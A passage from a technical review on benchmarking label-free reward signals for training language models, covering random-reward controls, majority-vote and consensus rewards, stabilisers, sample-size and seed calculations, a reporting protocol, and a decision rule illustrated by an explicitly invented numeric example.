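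*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers the third explanation, model strength. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards do it less damage. Gupta and Joshi report that this study found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains outside the Qwen family. The study's reply to the contamination argument is weaker because it contends that its training problems are absent from Qwen's listed training sources, when the concern is about the test problems.

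Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, challenge all three accounts with OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The test was newly generated school arithmetic:

| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, true reward | Mean gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | not given | 26.8 points |

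Mid-training is a later stage that uses selected, task-focused text. Memorising problems can't explain a 26.8-point gain on new ones. The quality of the rollouts can't explain all of it either, because the later checkpoint still gained more when both trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards (13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of rollouts, 4.5 against 0.6 with the other). The instruction in the prompt also mattered. When random tokens replaced the questions, a mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never passed 23% without it.

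The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run by its accuracy requires an answer key. The averages are better evidence. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Mao and colleagues also accept that the model may have learned to produce correct answers more reliably without learning any mathematics.

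The mechanism is still disputed, but a benchmark can be used without resolving it. The developer needs to run the random control on the same model and test splits as the internal reward, including the split of recent problems, and count only the internal reward's gain over the control.

### Separating elicitation from reward information

A common way to do this is to subtract the random-reward result from the true-reward result and credit the difference to the reward. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, objects that much of this difference may need no answer key, since a majority vote would also have produced it. With a_F for the accuracy of the untrained model, and a_R, a_S and a_T for accuracy after training on random, majority-vote and true rewards, the total gain from true rewards is exactly the sum of three differences:

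total gain = (a_R − a_F) + (a_S − a_R) + (a_T − a_S)

Gao calls the second term elicitation and the third reward design. For someone testing a majority-vote reward, the second term is what the reward adds to uninformative training, and the third is what it still lacks. Gao estimated the terms in a simulator and in small GRPO runs on GSM8K. The last row below applies the same formula to the MATH-500 gains that Shao and colleagues published:

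| Setting | Random − untrained | Majority − random | True − majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 20% of majorities correct | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 |
| Simulator, 50% correct | 0.0 | +7.9 | +20.7 |
| Simulator, 80% correct | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +21.4 | +5.7 | +2.0 |

In the simulator, elicitation accounts for nearly all of the difference between true and random rewards when the majority answer is usually right, but it is negative when the majority answer is usually wrong. The difference therefore can't be compared across models. The elicitation terms in the GRPO runs have the same signs, but those runs used 50 test problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the elicitation terms amount to two problems and one problem.

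Gao also uses the simulator to re-audit the published Qwen result and attributes 98% of the gain beyond random rewards to elicitation. The published figures give 74% (5.7 of 7.7 points). The simulator puts by far the largest term in those figures at zero because it describes each problem by a single number, which leaves no shared habits or answer formats for random training to change. The formula is worth using, but with measured values for all four accuracies.

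### Rewards with some outside information

Between the random and true rewards, the developer can add rewards that use a little outside information. They show how much an internal reward could gain from a few labels or a second model. A natural summary is the share of the gap closed, where a_M is accuracy after ordinary majority-vote training and a_I is accuracy with the intermediate reward:

share closed = (a_I − a_M) / (a_T − a_M)

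TRUER, the method of Shen and colleagues, trains a separate model on a small labelled set to recognise wrong majorities and correct minorities. During training on unlabelled problems, this rectifier checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if neither passes, the group gets no reward. Accuracy on the training problems was higher than with plain majority voting in all nine configurations, but the share closed varied a great deal:

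| Policy and problems | Rectifier | Reward accuracy, vote → TRUER | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 1.7B | 74.8% → 86.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 4B | 74.8% → 89.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 4B | 95.5% → 96.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 4B | 61.4% → 88.3% | 102.3% |

The third row has a better share than the first, but its whole gap was only about 1.2 points. In the last row, TRUER beat the true reward by one answer out of 960. The share also varies between runs. Shen and colleagues repeated the second configuration with three seeds, and the resulting accuracies imply shares of 38%, 64% and 46%. A benchmark should therefore always report the gap in points alongside the share.

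TRUER produced fewer false positives than majority voting but more false negatives. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on AMC 2023, majority voting wrongly rewarded 14,571 of 38,400 rollouts and TRUER wrongly rewarded 1,085, but TRUER failed to reward 2,956 correct rollouts, compared with 221 for majority voting.

Agreement between different models is another source of outside information. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from several families solve each problem once and used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B. This closed the whole gap between majority voting over the candidates and perfect selection on AIME 2024 (six problems out of 30), 53% of the gap on OlympiadBench and 13% on GPQA. When a single model scored its own candidates, it closed almost none of the gap. Liu did not train a policy on the consensus.

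Consensus fails when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose M models have average accuracy a and an error correlation of ρ, and a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s. Liu derives the share of problems on which all of them agree on that answer:

floor = s^M × Π_{j=0}^{M−1} [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is 0.093 for four models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4. The floor is 1.2% of problems with s = 0.6 and 6.1% with s = 0.9. Liu measured 0% on AIME, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. Training on consensus labels would reward the wrong answer on all of these problems, and requiring a larger majority wouldn't help.

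Self-verification on Countdown is a different kind of control because the policy judges its own solutions, helped only by the fact that checking them takes simple arithmetic. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, two Qwen3 base models trained this way on 4,000 puzzles reached higher accuracy on 1,000 held-out puzzles than with an entropy reward. The paper uses training curves to compare self-verification with true rewards and does not report a share of the gap. Models that followed instructions well were less sensitive to the wording of the verification prompt. A self-judgement reward that fails even on Countdown is unlikely to work on tasks where checking is hard.

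Gupta and Joshi describe several cheaper ways to anchor rewards to correct answers. One method rewarded the majority answer only if Lean accepted a proof of it, and averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for true rewards. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A third study checked answers with a tool whose precision was only 25% to 39%. Weighting votes by the tool's verdicts beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers it rejected made results worse. Rentschler and Roberts used a similar anchor when they mixed a few true answers into a judge's prompt.

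### Stabilisers that use no outside information

Other methods try to prevent collapse while staying purely internal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, use two. One takes the majority answer to a rephrased version of a question as the label for the original, and the reverse. The other takes the vote from a teacher, a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. Both make it harder for the policy to earn rewards by agreeing with itself on a trivial answer. Results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH were:

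| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 3.8% | 52.9% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 15.8% | 56.9% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 15.1% | 60.0% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 14.5% | 57.5% |
| True | 82.6% | 87.3% | 17.2% | 57.1% |

The paper emphasises that its method can beat true rewards on GSM8K. But the untrained model scored 27.8% on these school problems and 72.4% on much harder competition problems, which suggests that it could solve the school problems but lost marks for format. A run that rewarded only format would have shown how much of the GSM8K gain could come from learning the format alone. On AIME 2024, both stabilised rewards did slightly worse than plain voting.

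Selective Internal Feedback, from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, changes how a certainty reward compares answers. It sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty, averages them in several windows from the most to the least certain, and gives a reward of 1 only if the answer wins enough windows against at least three quarters of the other answers in its group. Averages over 12 benchmarks were:

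| Model | Untrained | Selective feedback, final checkpoint | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Plain self-certainty training eventually drove validation accuracy to zero on the first and third models while certainty rose, so the method clearly improves stability. Oddly, the method also beats true rewards on both Qwen models. Either the true-reward runs were poorly tuned, or the model also learns something from the internal reward that those runs left out, such as a better format. Qwen3-1.7B also fell from 88.1% to 83.6% on GSM8K, a loss the averages don't show.

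Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers without an external signal delay collapse but can't correct a consistently wrong majority. The wrong-majority split is therefore the most informative one for comparing these stabilisers with TRUER and other partly anchored rewards.

### How many rollouts a checkpoint needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in reward accuracy from p₁ = 0.80 to p₂ = 0.70, with an 80% chance of noticing it and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With p̄ as the average of the two, the standard formula for the number of independent rollouts at each checkpoint is

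n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives (1.200 + 0.512)² / 0.01, or about 293.

But rollouts for the same prompt are not independent, because if the vote is right, every reward in the group is right. With m rollouts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for the errors of a rule-based checker in groups of eight. Internal rewards may have a different correlation, but at 0.53 the multiplier would be 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, and n would rise from 293 to about 1,380 rollouts, or 173 prompts.

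| Fall in reward accuracy | Independent rollouts | Prompts with eight rollouts, ρ = 0.53 | Prompts, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 81 | 48 | 81 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 293 | 173 | 293 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 1,094 | 644 | 1,094 |

The last column matters because the correlation rises as the policy concentrates. Once all eight rollouts give the same answer, their rewards are all right or all wrong, and seven of the eight add no information. Even in that worst case, about 300 prompts per checkpoint are enough to detect a ten-point fall. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in the majority-vote run on DAPO fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. A collapse that large is easier to detect, and 35 prompts would usually have revealed it.

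Testing many checkpoints raises the risk of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 comparisons, the developer can test each at 0.25%. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 and n from 293 to about 560. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the number needed. If the results for a prompt at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many prompts.

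### Seeds and model families

More rollouts give a better measurement of one trained model, but they can't show whether another run with the same reward would end the same way. To test that, the developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds.

Random-reward controls need the most repeated runs because their rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction. At the early mid-training checkpoint of Mao and colleagues, four of eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four averaged no more than about 17%. At that success rate, a set of three runs would miss the gain entirely one time in eight.

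Rare collapses are also easy to miss. If three runs all stay stable, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), at 95% confidence. If one run in five collapses, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Collapse can depend on the seed, as in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi where training against a judge collapsed with five of ten seeds.

Average differences take fewer runs to measure. TRUER's three seeds beat majority voting by 3.28, 5.78 and 4.84 points. The average gain is 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 7.8, so three runs are enough to show that the method helped but not to estimate the gain precisely. A reasonable minimum is three runs per reward for a first comparison, and five for the random control and for any reward the developer plans to use.

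Repeating runs with different seeds doesn't replace testing different model families. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One method trained on the test questions using majority votes, and the other trained on a single labelled example. Both consistently helped the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. The developer should test at least two families, ideally including one with public training data, such as OLMo, and give a separate verdict for each.

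### What to report

The table below lists the main items in Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol and, in the last column, what an internal reward needs in addition:

| Theme | Gupta and Joshi's items | Additions for internal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version, extraction settings and length limit; the evaluation grader separately | Proof that the verifier played no part in the reward or in choosing checkpoints |
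| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end; attacks on model judges; share of invalid verdicts | Rates on problems with a wrong majority |
| Training | True reward beside training reward; best and final checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; seeds | Exact reward formula, tokens covered, group size, grading prompt |
| Evaluation | Several model families; random and format-only runs; recent test problems; a contamination test; results by problem and category | Shuffled, length and inverted runs; several starting prompts |
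| Label-free rewards | Reward accuracy as well as label accuracy | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy; share of groups with equal rewards |
| Release | Audited labels, verdicts and code | Full text of stored rollouts |

Under the protocol, entropy also should not be treated as a sign of health. Results for each problem are necessary because averages can hide large changes in which problems a model can solve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

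### A decision rule for the four claims

Before training, the developer writes down the planned number of steps, the thresholds and the largest acceptable loss on each split. Each of the four claims then gets its own verdict:

| Claim | Measurement | Supported if the 95% interval lies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set ranking | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Above 0.60 and above the length baseline |
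| On-policy ranking | The same on fresh answers, at every checkpoint up to the planned last step | Above 0.60 each time |
| True gain | Accuracy on new problems of the same kind at the planned last step, minus the best uninformative control | Above zero |
| Transfer | The same difference on each out-of-distribution split | Above zero on the split in question, with no unacceptable loss on the others |

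The claim is refuted if the interval lies entirely on the wrong side of its threshold, and undecided if the interval includes the threshold. The value of 0.60 is a choice, and a developer with noisy labels may want a higher one. For open-ended tasks, expert preferences replace accuracy.

The true reward has to beat the uninformative controls, and the inverted reward has to fall below them. If either condition fails, the run can't support a verdict on true gain, regardless of the internal reward's result.

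Adding the verdicts into one score would hide which claims were supported, and a developer needs to know that. Suppose each supported claim earned a point. A reward that ranks fixed answers well but ruins the policy would score 1, and so would one that ranks answers barely better than chance but still improves the policy on new problems of the same kind. Only the first reward could help choose among answers from an unchanged model, and only the second could help train one. Selection needs the first claim, training needs the third, and training for use in a new field also needs the fourth. If the third claim fails, the second claim and the comparison of gradients help explain why.

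### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer plans to train a policy for 400 steps with a certainty reward, using the mathematics and code splits from the earlier example. On the starting policy's answers, the reward has a pairwise accuracy of 0.78 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.81), compared with 0.57 for the length baseline. The developer then trains with each reward five times. The policy starts at 50% on mathematics and 40% on code:

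| Training reward | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 400 | Code, step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 63% | 43% |
| Certainty | 57% | 44% | 33% |
| Format-only | 54% | 54% | 40% |
| Random | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| Inverted | 38% | 9% | 21% |

If runs with the same reward differ by a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two rewards has a margin of error of about 4 points. The controls pass on mathematics, because the true reward scores 9 points higher than the format-only reward and the inverted reward does far worse than either. On code, the true reward's 3-point lead is within the margin of error, so this set-up can detect a loss in code but would probably miss a small gain.

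| Claim | Result for the certainty reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set ranking | 0.78 (0.75 to 0.81) | Supported |
| On-policy ranking | 0.68 at step 100, 0.51 (0.47 to 0.55) at step 400 | Refuted |
| True gain | 10 points below format-only (6 to 14 below) | Refuted |
| Transfer to code | 7 points below format-only (3 to 11 below) | Refuted |

The developer should not train with this reward for 400 steps, but can use it to pick the best of several mathematics answers from the starting policy.

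Accuracy at step 100 was 7 points above the start, but the format-only reward accounts for 4 of those points and the remaining 3 are within the margin of error, so the gain is not a good reason to stop there. To detect a true difference of 3 points with 80% power, the developer would need about 12 runs per reward, and would have to fix step 100 as the stopping point before starting them.
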